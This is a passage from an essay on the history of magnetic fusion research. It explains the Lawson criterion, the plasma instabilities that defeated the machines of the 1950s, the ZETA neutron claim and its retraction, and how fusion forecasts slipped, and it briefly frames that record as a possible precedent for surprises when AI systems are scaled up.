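# Plasma instabilities and the slipping forecasts of fusion power, and what they suggest about AI

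## What a fusion machine must achieve and how its success is forecast

Nuclear fusion, the process that heats the sun, joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. Around 1950, physicists in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union secretly began looking for a controlled version that could run a power station. Researchers have forecast working reactors many times since, but no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. The preface to Xie's *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) opens with the old complaint that fusion has always been "thirty years away".

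Part of the trouble has been physical. Several times, a larger or hotter machine lost heat much faster than its designers had calculated from smaller ones. AI developers also plan each new system by extrapolating from smaller ones, so the fusion record may be a precedent for surprises that come with scale. To judge whether it is, we need to know what fusion researchers were trying to achieve and how they forecast when they would achieve it.

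### Temperature, density and energy confinement time

Most designs burn two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei fuse to produce an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) with 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy and a neutron with 14.1 MeV. The neutron has no charge, so it flies out of the fuel with four fifths of the energy. A magnetic field can hold the charged alpha particle, which then heats the fuel around it.

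Both fuel nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so only fast ones come close enough to fuse. In lectures at Berkeley, *Three Lectures on Controlled Thermonuclear Power Production*, York (1952) showed that the chance of fusion is almost zero at a particle energy of about one thousand electronvolts (1 keV) and large at 100 keV. Physicists quote plasma temperatures in the same unit, and 1 keV corresponds to 11.6 million degrees. The average particle can have much less than 100 keV because the fastest ones do most of the fusing. But hot electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that below 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, this radiation removes more power than the alpha particles supply, however well the machine holds its heat. Magnetic machines aim for 10 to 20 keV, and the commonly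 quoted figure of 100 million degrees is roughly the bottom of that range.

At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from nuclei. Its density determines how often nuclei collide, and because each reaction needs two nuclei, fusion power rises as the square of the density. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, estimated that a steady reactor would run at about one hundred-thousandth of the density of air and still release about ten megawatts per cubic metre.

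The remaining quantity is the energy confinement time, which is the heat stored in the plasma divided by the rate at which the plasma loses heat. If it is half a second, the heating has to replace all the plasma's heat every half second. The University of Texas text *Lawson Criterion* points out that this definition assumes nothing about how the heat escapes. Experimenters can therefore measure a confinement time without understanding why the plasma loses heat at that rate.

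### The Lawson criterion, the triple product and Q

In 1955 John Lawson, a young engineer in the British programme, worked out how large these quantities have to be. According to ITER's *Lawson's magic formula*, his colleagues were optimistic and he wanted proof for himself. The modern version of his calculation balances heat gained against heat lost.

Take a plasma with n fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, at temperature T. The number of reactions per second in each cubic metre is n²⟨σv⟩/4, where ⟨σv⟩, the reactivity, depends only on temperature. Each reaction leaves an alpha particle's energy, ε, in the plasma. The stored heat is 3nT, so the plasma leaks heat at the rate 3nT/τ, where τ is the energy confinement time, and it also radiates C·n²·√T, with C a known constant. The plasma keeps itself hot if

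n²⟨σv⟩ε/4 ≥ 3nT/τ + C·n²·√T

and dividing through by n² and rearranging gives

nτ ≥ 3T / (⟨σv⟩ε/4 − C·√T).

This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, the state in which a plasma needs no outside heating. Density and confinement time enter only as a product, so a designer can trade one for the other. A designer cannot trade temperature in this way, because everything on the right-hand side depends on it. For example, Alcator C, a small machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exceeded Lawson's minimum product of density and time, 6 × 10¹⁹ seconds per cubic metre, but at a temperature of about 1.5 keV, a tenth of what a reactor needs. Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (1984) used that minimum as its threshold.

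Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product, nTτ. It suits magnetic machines because stability limits the plasma's pressure, which is proportional to nT. The triple product needed for ignition is lowest at the temperature where a given pressure requires the shortest confinement time. For deuterium and tritium that temperature is about 14 keV. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that ignition there requires a triple product of 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, a useful benchmark for a reactor.

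Q is the fusion power produced divided by the heating power put into the plasma. Q = 1 is scientific breakeven, and ignition corresponds to an infinite Q. Since alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion energy, they heat the plasma as much as the outside source does only at Q = 5. Breakeven requires a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰, about a sixth of the ignition value.

A power plant needs far more than breakeven. Wurzel and Hsu take typical efficiencies for a magnetic machine: 70 per cent of the electricity sent to the heating systems reaches the plasma, and a steam plant turns 40 per cent of the heat that comes out into electricity. If the heating systems draw 100 megawatts, the plasma receives 70. At Q = 1, 140 megawatts of heat come out, and the generators return 56 megawatts of electricity. The plant covers its own consumption only at a Q of about 2.6, and at Q = 20 it returns 588 megawatts.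 Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical magnetic fusion requires a Q of roughly 20 or more, which by the same heat balance takes about four fifths of the ignition triple product.

These thresholds assume a pure plasma with the same temperature and density throughout. Real plasmas are hottest in the middle and contain impurities, so their central values have to be higher. The American machine TFTR reached a central triple product of 7.9 × 10²⁰ in 1995, well above the idealised figure for breakeven, yet its best Q was 0.27. Its ions were at 43 keV, far hotter than the temperature at which a given pressure yields the most fusion power. A later update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), singles out temperature as the thing to check in any triple-product claim.

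### How a magnetic field holds a plasma

A charged particle in a magnetic field moves in a helix, circling a field line as it slides along it. A strong field makes the circles small compared with the vessel, so the particle cannot simply fly sideways into the wall. Nothing stops it along the line, so a straight tube of plasma drains through its ends. Post estimated that a steady reactor would need a tube hundreds of kilometres long to make these losses negligible.

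Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends but creates a different problem. The coils are closer together at the hole of the ring, so the field is stronger there than at the outer edge. Each particle then circles a little more tightly on one side of its orbit than on the other, so the orbit drifts up or down. Positive and negative particles drift in opposite directions, so charge builds up at the top and bottom of the tube, and the resulting electric field pushes the whole plasma to the outer wall. York put the time this takes at about a thousandth of a second, while an average nucleus in such a machine would need about thirty seconds to react.

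The remedy is to twist the field lines so that each one winds around the tube as it goes around the ring. Each line then passes through both the top and the bottom of the tube, so charge can flow along it and cancel the pile-up. The Princeton astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer based his stellarator on this idea and called the twist a rotational transform (*Theory of Confinement in the Stellarator*, 1957). The stellarator uses external coils to produce the twist, while the tokamak, which later came to dominate the field, gets most of its twist from a current flowing in the plasma itself.

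### Classical diffusion

Even a perfect field leaks slowly, because particles collide. Between collisions a particle stays on its field line. A collision shifts the centre of its circle sideways by about one gyration radius, ρ, in a random direction. A walker who takes N random steps ends up, typically, only √N steps from the start. To reach a wall at distance a, the particle therefore needs about (a/ρ)² collisions, and if collisions come at intervals of t seconds, the escape time is

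τ ≈ (a/ρ)² · t.

York calculated how long a particle would stay confined in deuterium at 30 keV, in a field of 2 tesla and a tube with a radius of 30 centimetres. According to his formulas, the particle collides every 6.5 milliseconds and moves a step of about 2.2 centimetres each time. The wall is fourteen steps away, but a random walk takes about 190 collisions to reach it, so the particle stays for 1.25 seconds.

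Doubling the field halves the gyration radius and cuts the leakage to a quarter. Doubling the tube's radius multiplies the confinement time by four. Higher temperature also lengthens confinement, because faster particles collide less often, and this outweighs the effect of their wider circles. The collision rate and the leakage rate both rise in proportion to density, so under classical diffusion the product nτ does not depend on density.

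For York's tube, nτ comes to 7.5 × 10²⁰, more than four times what deuterium and tritium need for ignition. The density he chose is too high for a 2-tesla field, because the plasma's pressure would be over three times what the field can balance. A lower density fixes this without changing nτ. By this calculation, a tube 60 centimetres across was enough for ignition, with a field that ordinary copper coils could supply.

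York said this depended on a "quiescent" plasma, one without internal oscillations. He calculated that the field would then improve the insulation by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³, which he considered just about adequate. With oscillations, he noted, the heat loss would be roughly the geometric mean of the losses with and without a field, reducing the improvement to a factor of less than five million. Spitzer was also careful to limit his 1957 proof of confinement to equilibrium. He discussed instabilities, small disturbances that feed themselves and grow, in a separate chapter, and wrote that nobody understood what electrostatic oscillations might do.

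### From a measurement to a date

Forecasters start with the confinement time measured in an existing fusion machine. They choose a size, magnetic field and temperature for the next machine and use a rule to calculate its confinement time. In the 1950s the rule was classical diffusion. Designers now use confinement scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to data from many machines. Forecasters then add the years needed to design, build and commission the machine, and repeat the process for every machine they think must come before a power plant.

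The projections in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update show the size of the step. JET was a European tokamak in England, SPARC belongs to the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and ITER is an international project in France. Each triple product is the other values in its row multiplied together.

| Machine | Ion temperature (keV) | Ion density (per m³) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
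|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET, measured 1997 | 28 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.51 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ |
| SPARC, projected for 2027 | 20 | 4 × 10²⁰ | 0.77 | 6.2 × 10²¹ |
| ITER, projected for 2039 | 20 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

ITER's figure requires heat to stay in the plasma seven times as long as it did in JET. Nobody can check that directly until ITER runs, and if the rule is wrong, correcting it may require building another machine, which would take years.

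An error in predicted confinement is less serious if it is a constant factor than if it grows as the plasma approaches reactor conditions. Post argued in 1971 that confinement ten times worse than classical would be no great worry, because a somewhat larger machine could make up the lost confinement time. Under the square law, the radius would have to grow by a factor of 3.2 and the volume, if the shape stayed the same, by about 32. The larger machine would be expensive, but the increase in size would be limited. His argument depends on the penalty staying at ten as the plasma gets bigger and hotter. Under Bohm diffusion, a much faster leakage that grows with temperature, the penalty rises on the way to reactor conditions.

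Post's timetable put the first applications of fusion power in the 1980s, provided that the next five years of confinement research went well and budgets rose.

### Three goals, and two ways of being late

Forecasts of "fusion" can refer to quite different achievements. One is scientific breakeven, Q = 1, which is a result about the plasma. The first machine to reach it was a laser, the National Ignition Facility in California, which achieved a Q of 1.5 in December 2022 and whose best shot had reached 4.13 by April 2025. No tokamak in Wurzel and Hsu's tables has reached breakeven; the tokamak record is JET's 0.64, from 1997. The laser result is also a long way from generating electricity. Wurzel and Hsu expect the laser in a power plant to turn a tenth of its electricity into light. Even at that efficiency, a Q of 4.13 would return as fusion energy only about 40 per cent of the electricity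 drawn.

A demonstration plant has to deliver net electricity, which depends on the efficiencies above, the steam plant and the supply of tritium. A commercial plant must do this reliably and at a price that customers will pay. Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and public acceptance as dimensions of progress as important as energy gain, and a machine can do well on one and badly on another. Because breakeven and commercial power are different goals, comparing a 1970 date for the first with a 2000 date for the second can suggest a delay that does not exist.

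Slip is how much later a new forecast puts the date of the same goal. If a forecaster in 1980 expects a commercial plant in 2000, and one in 1990 expects it in 2020, the slip is twenty years, although the expected wait has grown by only ten, from twenty years to thirty. A goal that is always thirty years away slips by one year every year. When a new result moves the forecast date earlier, the slip is negative.

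A hidden obstacle is a difficulty that earlier machines did not show, or showed only in a harmless form, and that the plan did not allow for. The drift in a simple ring does not qualify, since York and Spitzer had worked it out on paper and designed around it. Instabilities could qualify even though both men mentioned them, because York's estimate of the leakage left them out. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr. and The Ultimate Energy Source* quotes Spitzer as later saying of the stellarator that at each step "we have had to solve unexpected problems". A forecast can also slip without a hidden obstacle, for instance when a government cuts the budget on which a timetable such as Post's depended.

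## The first plans and the first instabilities, 1951 to 1958

### Spitzer's staged plan

On 24 March 1951 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, announced that Ronald Richter, a physicist working for him, had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it led Lyman Spitzer to think about how a magnetic field might hold a fusion plasma. He came up with the stellarator, which was at first a tube bent into a figure eight so that the drift of particles in one bend cancelled the drift in the other. On 11 May he took the idea to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which began secretly funding his project at Princeton on 1 July. *Highlights in Early Stellarator Research at Princeton* (1998), by Stix, who built and ran some of the early machines, describes the reports that Spitzer wrote over the following months.

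The first report, dated 23 July 1951, contains the calculations behind the programme. Spitzer calculated that a straight tube of deuterium and tritium with a radius of 50 centimetres, at 100 million degrees in a field of 2 tesla, would generate 37,000 watts of fusion power per centimetre of length. The same length would lose 510 watts as X-rays and 530 watts by classical diffusion, though he suspected that the diffusion figure was ten times too high. The alpha particles would keep about 7,400 watts of the fusion power in the plasma, which was seven times the losses.

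Spitzer planned to reach a reactor in three steps, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. A small Model A would heat a plasma to one million degrees and show whether a stellarator could create and confine one. A larger Model B would follow, and then Model C, essentially a prototype power reactor, would reach 100 million degrees. Under this plan, Princeton would know within four years of 1951, by 1955, whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, Model C would be running within a decade, by about 1961.

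Spitzer calculated his loss figure as if each particle moved independently between collisions, in a field fixed by the coils. But the particles in a plasma carry charge and current. When some of them shift, they change the fields that act on all the others, so a small shift can cause a larger one.

IFP attributes the early optimism to this assumption, and the numbers in the plan do depend on it. But Spitzer had seen the danger, and eight days after the first report he finished a second, on possible oscillations in the stellarator. In it he cited David Bohm's finding, from work on electric arcs in magnetic fields, that plasma crossed the field much faster than collisions allowed. With so many particles and so few collisions, Spitzer wrote, "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising". He had no way to derive a loss rate from this, and the timetable made no allowance for such behavior.

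By August 1954, when only the small Model A was working, Spitzer and four engineers from General Electric and Westinghouse had completed a 281-page study of a full power station, Model D. Its plasma tube would be 165 metres long, its copper coils would weigh 20,000 tons, and the station would deliver between 0.6 and 17 gigawatts of electricity, depending on the strength of the magnetic field. The team described the design as optimistic and highly tentative, and assumed that confinement and heating would be adequate.

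### Why quick success looked plausible

Nuclear physicists had recently gone from a discovery to a working machine in a few years. They discovered the neutron in 1932 and ran the first controlled chain reaction in 1942 (Hayes 2017, *Applications of Nuclear Physics*). IFP counts four years from the discovery of fission to that first reactor, and less than three years of development for the hydrogen bomb, which Spitzer had worked on.

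Fission had also scaled up well. The first reactor, a graphite and uranium pile in Chicago, initially ran at half a watt. In September 1944 engineers started the B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, designed for 250 megawatts, five hundred million times as much. The neutrons in a reactor almost never collide with one another, so they travel through the uranium and graphite independently. Whether the chain reaction keeps going depends on a single number, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the one before. That ratio is a product of separate factors, such as how many neutrons each absorption in the fuel yields and what fraction escape from the pile. Physicists could measure the factors in small assemblies and multiply them together to predict how a large reactor would behave.

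Even so, scaling up produced a surprise at Hanford. Within hours of reaching high power, the reactor shut itself down because xenon-135, a fission product, had built up in the fuel and was absorbing neutrons. Earlier piles had made too little xenon for anyone to notice. The builders could treat xenon as one more loss of neutrons in their existing calculation, and they had left room for extra uranium, so they overcame the problem within months. Designers of fusion machines had no such list of factors to correct, because the particles in a plasma help to make the field that holds them.

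The hydrogen bomb was an even weaker guide. It confirmed that fusion fuel burns when it is hot and dense enough. But only the fuel's inertia holds a bomb together, for well under a microsecond, so its designers learned nothing about magnetic confinement.

The best-known forecast of the period relied on the same comparison. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. A commemorative booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2008), reprints his remarks on fusion. He told the delegates there was "no basic scientific knowledge in our possession today to show that it is impossible" to obtain energy from controlled fusion. He called the technological problems formidable, but noted that less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi first released energy in an atomic pile. He predicted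 that within twenty years "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", and that this would solve the world's energy problem forever.

Bhabha's literal forecast was of a method of releasing energy, not a power station. Time's *Science* (1955) reported it as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975, which is a fair reading given his remark about the world's energy problem. Some scientists at the conference thought him highly optimistic, but he replied that he was being conservative and that fusion power might come sooner. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time, barring an unforeseen breakthrough.

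Neither part of Bhabha's argument concerns plasma. The absence of a proof that something is impossible is a weak reason to expect it in twenty years, and how quickly fission was developed is relevant only if fusion faces similar obstacles. Others also predicted twenty years, and an article in Princeton Alumni Weekly from the 1950s gave that as the usual forecast. In July 1955 *Time* reported rumours, which the IAEA quotes, that some power companies feared fusion would make their planned uranium plants obsolete before they were finished.

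### The pinch, and how it breaks up

Spitzer used external coils, while the British programme used the pinch, in which a current through the plasma supplies the confining field. Peter Thonemann at Oxford and George Thomson in London both worked on it in the 1940s. James Tuck, who knew the British work, built a pinch at Los Alamos and called it the Perhapsatron because he doubted that it would achieve fusion.

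A pinch begins with a tube of thin gas and a bank of charged capacitors. The capacitors discharge through the gas, which ionises and carries a large current along the tube. Every current makes a magnetic field that circles around it, and this field pushes the moving charges inward, for the same reason that two parallel wires attract each other when their currents run the same way. The plasma pulls away from the wall and contracts into a narrow column. Compression heats it, and so does its electrical resistance. The column stops shrinking when the pressure of the plasma balances that of the field, which happens when

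I² = 16π·N·T/μ₀

where I is the current, N the number of nuclei in each metre of the column, T the temperature in units of energy and μ₀ the magnetic constant. For 10¹⁹ nuclei per metre at 10 keV, the current has to be 800,000 amperes. That was a lot, but within reach, and because the temperature rises as the square of the current, ten times the current should give a hundred times the temperature. To avoid losing heat through electrodes at the ends, experimenters could bend the tube into a ring and drive the current with a transformer.

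In theory, the balance holds for a perfectly straight and even column. If the column is slightly narrower at one place, the same current passes through this neck, so the field at its surface is stronger there. If the neck is ten per cent narrower, the field is 11 per cent stronger and its inward pressure 23 per cent higher. The plasma in the neck does not build up pressure to match, because it can flow away along the column on either side. The neck narrows further, which strengthens the field again, until the column pinches off. Physicists call this the sausage instability, after the string of bulges it leaves.

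The kink instability starts from a slight bend in the column. The field forms rings around the column, and where the column bends, the rings are closer together on the inside of the curve than on the outside. The field is therefore stronger on the inside and pushes the bend outward. This brings the rings on the inside even closer together, so the bend grows until the column hits the wall.

Neither process depends on collisions. The plasma moves as a body at roughly the speed of its nuclei, which is about 200 kilometres per second at 10 million degrees. A column with a radius of 10 centimetres moves that distance in half a microsecond, and a few such intervals are enough to destroy it. At a density of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, ignition requires the plasma to hold its heat for nearly two seconds, so an unprotected pinch falls short by a factor of around a million.

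In the mid-1950s theorists in Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out a partial cure. If the plasma traps a magnetic field that runs along the column, a neck squeezes that field too. The trapped field's pressure rises as the inverse fourth power of the radius, while the pressure of the pinching field rises only as the inverse square, so the neck widens again. A thick metal wall helps against long kinks because an approaching column induces currents in the metal that repel it. The British built their largest machine, ZETA, on this principle.

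### The interchange instability and the limit on current

Confinement by external coils has its own instability. Post compared it to a ball perched on a hill, with the plasma as the ball and regions of weaker field as the downhill direction. If a small bulge of plasma pushes out into weaker field, its positive and negative particles drift in opposite directions, as they do in a simple ring, and charge collects on the two sides of the bulge. The electric field between the sides pushes the bulge further out, while magnetic field moves inward on either side of it. Physicists call this the interchange instability because plasma and field trade places. The plasma expands as it moves outward, and the energy this releases drives the motion. Post estimated that a plasma would slide to the wall in microseconds.

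He also described two remedies. In a magnetic well, the coils shape the field so that it grows stronger in every direction away from the plasma, which then sits like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Mikhail Ioffe and his co-workers in Moscow first tested this in 1961 in a mirror machine, a straight tube with a stronger field at each end that reflects particles. In a sheared field, neighbouring layers of field lines wind around the tube at different angles. A bulge that lines up with one layer cuts across the next, so the charge on its sides can drain away along the field lines.

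The other theoretical result of these years limits the current a ring of plasma can carry. Add a strong field along the column, from external coils, and the column stiffens, because field lines resist bending much as stretched strings do. A kink can get around this stiffness if it is a helix with the same pitch as the field lines, since the lines then shift sideways without stretching. In a closed ring the longest such helix makes one turn around the tube in one circuit. The column is safe from it as long as a field line at the plasma's edge takes more than one circuit to wind once around. For a plasma of radius a, in a ring of radius R and an external field B, that condition is

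I < 2π·a²·B / (μ₀·R).

The limit is named after Martin Kruskal at Princeton and Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow, who derived it independently. It severely constrains the pinch. If the column of 800,000 amperes has a radius of 10 centimetres and runs around a ring one metre in radius, its own field at the surface is 1.6 tesla, but the limit requires an external field of 16 tesla. At that strength the plasma's pressure is about one per cent of what the external field could balance, so most of the field from an expensive magnet is used to keep the column from kinking.

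The tokamak makes this trade-off by combining a strong external field with a modest current and a thin plasma. Stix notes that Spitzer considered the same arrangement in January 1952 but rejected it because nobody could sustain such a current steadily and it would probably set off oscillations.

Theory was ahead of experiment on the interchange instability. Kruskal and his colleague Martin Schwarzschild published the underlying calculation in 1954, and Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb physicist, warned the American fusion laboratories about it the same year, long before Ioffe's experiment. Kruskal also calculated the current limit before Princeton's experimenters saw their plasmas break up as the heating current approached it. The order is harder to settle for the kink and the sausage because the work was secret. Pinch columns were visibly breaking up in British and American laboratories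 at about the time that Kruskal and Schwarzschild were analysing the kink, so the safest conclusion is that theory and experiment identified these instabilities at about the same time.

### What Models A and B reached

Model A began operating early in 1953. It was a table-top machine, a figure eight of glass tubing 5 centimetres across and 3.5 metres long, with a magnetic field of 0.1 tesla. It met part of its purpose by producing a plasma, but according to IFP the plasma reached only about half the planned temperature and disappeared far more quickly than theory predicted.

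Model B became a series of machines. Its tube was no wider than Model A's, but its pulsed field was designed to reach 5 tesla. The coils of the first two versions had too little bracing to keep the field in shape. The third had rigid supports and a clean steel vacuum chamber, and Stix gives its best temperature as 100 electronvolts, a little over a million degrees. So Model B reached the temperature planned for Model A some years late, and it too lost its plasma quickly.

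Engineering improvements raised the temperature without stopping the loss. Stix and Richard Palladino tried a divertor on B-64, a machine with square corners. A divertor is a side chamber that draws off the outer layer of plasma before it can touch the wall and pick up impurities. The ions became five times hotter, reaching 50 electronvolts. With the same parts in a simpler racetrack layout and a strong current through the plasma, the temperature exceeded 100 electronvolts. Stix notes that this version was in effect America's first tokamak.

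The clearest evidence came from B-3, which started in 1958. Its builders had added helical windings to shear the field and suppress the instabilities that theorists had found, but the windings made no difference to confinement. Under a wide range of conditions the plasma leaked out at about three times the rate of Bohm diffusion, and confinement never lasted more than a few tens of microseconds. York's classical formula gives roughly a tenth of a second, several thousand times longer, for a tube of this size at 4 tesla with a plasma at 100 electronvolts and 10¹⁹ nuclei per cubic metre.

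Individual particles, meanwhile, behaved as Spitzer had calculated. The first versions of Model B occasionally gave off X-rays of several hundred kilovolts. Electrons can reach such energies only by going around the machine many times, so a few fast electrons must have stayed in the field while most of the plasma escaped. But the independent-particle picture failed for the plasma as a whole, which Spitzer later described as full of "shimmies and wiggles and turbulences".

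Model C began running on schedule in 1961, ten years after Spitzer's first report, but its builders had already changed its purpose. In September 1958, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the project had more than two hundred staff and described the unfinished Model C as a facility for more advanced research, without mentioning a prototype reactor. Its plasma reached about one million degrees, a hundredth of the temperature in the original plan.

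### ZETA

The British built the most ambitious fusion machine of the 1950s. ZETA, the Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly, started up in August 1957 at Harwell, the country's main atomic research centre. Its vacuum vessel was an aluminium ring about three metres across with a bore of one metre, while many other machines had tubes only a few centimetres wide. A large transformer drove pulses of up to about 200,000 amperes through deuterium gas, each lasting a few thousandths of a second. The current was several times the Kruskal-Shafranov limit for ZETA's weak external field, so the designers relied on the trapped field and the metal wall to hold the column steady.

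Within weeks the detectors were counting neutrons, eventually up to about a million per pulse. A hot deuterium plasma should give off neutrons, because half of all fusions between two deuterium nuclei produce one. The fusion energy was only about a millionth of a joule per pulse, but the question was whether the neutrons were thermonuclear, meaning that they came from random collisions between nuclei throughout a hot gas. If they were, the yield would rise steeply as the machine got hotter.

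A second measurement agreed with the first. Impurity atoms in the plasma emit light at sharply defined wavelengths, and their motion towards or away from the observer broadens each spectral line, so the line's width measures how fast they move. The widths implied temperatures of up to five million degrees, at which a thermonuclear plasma of ZETA's density would emit about as many neutrons as the detectors were counting.

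Harwell announced the results in late January 1958, together with American pinch results. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters that he was "90 per cent certain" that ZETA had produced controlled nuclear reactions. The newspapers left out his uncertainty. The IAEA quotes headlines that announced a British sun and ranked the achievement above the Russian Sputnik, launched less than four months earlier.

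Physicists already had grounds for doubt. Spitzer pointed out in a companion paper that the current heats electrons first, and that electrons pass heat to the nuclei too slowly to have warmed them so much in so short a pulse. There was also a Soviet precedent. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet atomic project, had lectured at Harwell on the possibility of thermonuclear reactions in a gas discharge. He told his hosts that straight pinches in the Soviet Union had emitted neutrons that were not thermonuclear. When an instability suddenly narrows or bends the current channel, it induces a high voltage, which can accelerate a few nuclei to tens of thousands of electronvolts. These produce neutrons when they hit other nuclei, even in a cool plasma.

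Basil Rose and two colleagues at Harwell devised a test that could tell the two sources apart. In a thermonuclear plasma, the nuclei that fuse move in random directions, so neutrons leave with the same average energy, 2.45 MeV, in every direction. If an electric field has driven the nuclei along the current, neutrons leaving in that direction have more energy and those leaving the opposite way have less. For a 20 keV nucleus striking one at rest, the neutrons would have about 2.6 MeV going forwards and 2.3 MeV going backwards, which is a measurable difference.

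Rose's team placed a cloud chamber in line with ZETA's current and measured the neutrons' energies from the visible tracks of the nuclei they struck. When the team reversed the current, the energies shifted, which would not have happened if the neutrons had come from a thermonuclear plasma. They came from a minority of nuclei driven in the direction of the current. The light from the impurities had also misled the physicists, because churning of the plasma widens spectral lines just as heat does.

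Harwell withdrew the claim in May 1958, about four months after making it. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, lists the episode as the first of fusion's false starts after Perón's. Similar neutrons had also raised hopes for a while in American pinch machines. The IAEA calls Cockcroft's statement a reasonable and honest estimate. It was honest, but both pieces of evidence for it were weaker than they looked, since the same instability could produce the neutrons and the broad lines. ZETA was still useful. In later work, its magnetic field sometimes rearranged itself so that the field near the edge ran backwards, and the plasma then settled into a quiet phase with better confinement.

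### Geneva, September 1958

At the second United Nations conference in Geneva that September, Britain and the United States announced that they had fully declassified their fusion research, and the Soviet Union presented its own programme. Delegates submitted 109 papers on fusion, 65 of them American. The United States also brought four working devices, which scientists ran at the conference.

Each side had feared that another was far ahead, but they found that they had tried much the same machines in isolation and met the same obstacle. Dale Meade, an American fusion physicist writing in the IAEA booklet, says that neither side of the Cold War had a solution to the plasma instabilities. Time's *Science* (1958) reported that no country could yet claim with certainty to have achieved controlled fusion, even on an impractical laboratory scale. Tuck came closest, with a Los Alamos device called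 Scylla that squeezed its plasma with a sudden pulse of external magnetic field. He thought its neutrons were probably thermonuclear, and later measurements supported him, but Scylla held its plasma for only microseconds. After the conference, Herold (1959), in *A Post-Geneva Review of Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, judged containment and heating "far from satisfactory" in every device under study.

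Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, told the conference that discussing results across borders mattered more than any of the separate investigations, which had not yet brought physicists much nearer to their goal. He did not wish to be pessimistic, but he warned against underestimating the difficulties. Ksenia Razumova, then a young member of the Soviet team, recalled that at a fusion conference in Salzburg three years later he attacked colleagues who believed they had measured thermonuclear neutrons, and refused a request to be more tolerant. In his closing remarks, he said physicists had believed that the doors to very high temperatures would open at the first strong push, and that this had proved as unfounded as a sinner's hope of reaching Paradise without passing through Purgatory. He had little doubt that they would solve the problem eventually, but "we do not know how long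 we shall have to remain in Purgatory".

At Geneva, Teller compared the state of the field with the early days of flight, when engineers needed to understand turbulent flow and nobody did. He expected surprises, and doubted that physicists were yet clever enough to recognise them. He also gave the latest date for fusion power, mostly for reasons unrelated to plasma. He argued that neutrons and gamma rays would damage the reactor's materials, and that this and other difficulties would make the energy too costly to exploit before the end of the century.

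The dates that people gave in 1958 refer to several different goals:

| Forecaster | Goal | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer's plan, 1951 | Learn whether controlled fusion is possible | 1955 | IFP |
| Spitzer's plan, 1951 | Run a near-prototype reactor | About 1961 | IFP |
| Bhabha, 1955, repeated in 1958 | Generate fusion electricity | 1975 | Time |
| Thonemann, 1958 | Learn whether fusion can generate electricity | By 1968 | IAEA |
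| Thonemann and Cockcroft, 1958 | Learn whether a fusion power station is economic | 1978 or later | IAEA |
| Teller, 1958 | Economic fusion power | Not before 2000 | IAEA |

Bhabha repeated his date in 1958, so his forecast did not slip. The closest comparison is between Spitzer's first goal and Thonemann's, which both concern whether fusion can work. The expected date for an answer moved from 1955 to 1968, a slip of thirteen years in seven years. The two men ran different programmes, and Thonemann was speaking a few months after the ZETA retraction, so part of the gap may be a difference in temperament. But Thonemann and Cockcroft had also stopped giving a date for a reactor, and instead gave dates for finding out whether one was possible and then whether it would be economical.

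Cockcroft said in his summary of the conference that the important question was now whether a plasma would stay stable as experimenters fed in more and more energy, rather than where the neutrons came from.

An IAEA official, H. de Laboulaye, wrote privately to his director general that month that industrial fusion was very far away, if any of the existing approaches succeeded at all. Scientists kept giving estimates in public. Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who had gone to Geneva, remembered that the press would not accept "we don't know", so fusion scientists said "20 years or more" because nobody could predict what would happen over so long a period. Fifty years later he thought it might have been a mistake to give numbers at all.

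## Bohm diffusion and the stagnation of the 1960s

During the 1960s physicists learned to stop the violent instabilities that threw a whole plasma at the wall in microseconds, but a slower leak remained in nearly every ring-shaped machine. The leak so often matched a formula that David Bohm had proposed for a quite different device that some physicists wondered whether the formula was a law of nature.

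### Bohm's formula

During the Second World War, Bohm worked with Eric Burhop and Harrie Massey on separating uranium isotopes for the American bomb project. Their equipment made ions in an electric arc that ran along a strong magnetic field. Plasma crossed the field much faster than collisions could explain. Bohm blamed sound-like waves among the ions, and suggested that the plasma spread with a diffusion coefficient of

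D = kT/(16eB)

where T is the temperature of the electrons, k Boltzmann's constant, e the charge of an electron and B the magnetic field. D has units of square metres per second, and a larger D means a faster leak. When the work appeared in 1949, Bohm warned that the coefficient might be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Ohkawa and Rostoker, physicists at the American company General Atomic, gave a simple argument for the formula in *Plasma Confinement In the Toroidal Multipole* in December 1967. Suppose that turbulence fills the plasma with eddies of width λ, and that the voltage across each eddy is about kT/e, which makes an electron's electrical energy comparable to its thermal energy. The electric field in the eddy is then about kT/(eλ). A plasma in crossed electric and magnetic fields drifts at a speed equal to the electric field divided by the magnetic field, here kT/(eBλ). An eddy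 carries plasma a distance λ at that speed, and the diffusion coefficient is roughly the distance times the speed, or kT/(eB). The eddy width cancels out, and the result matches Bohm's formula except for the factor of 1/16.

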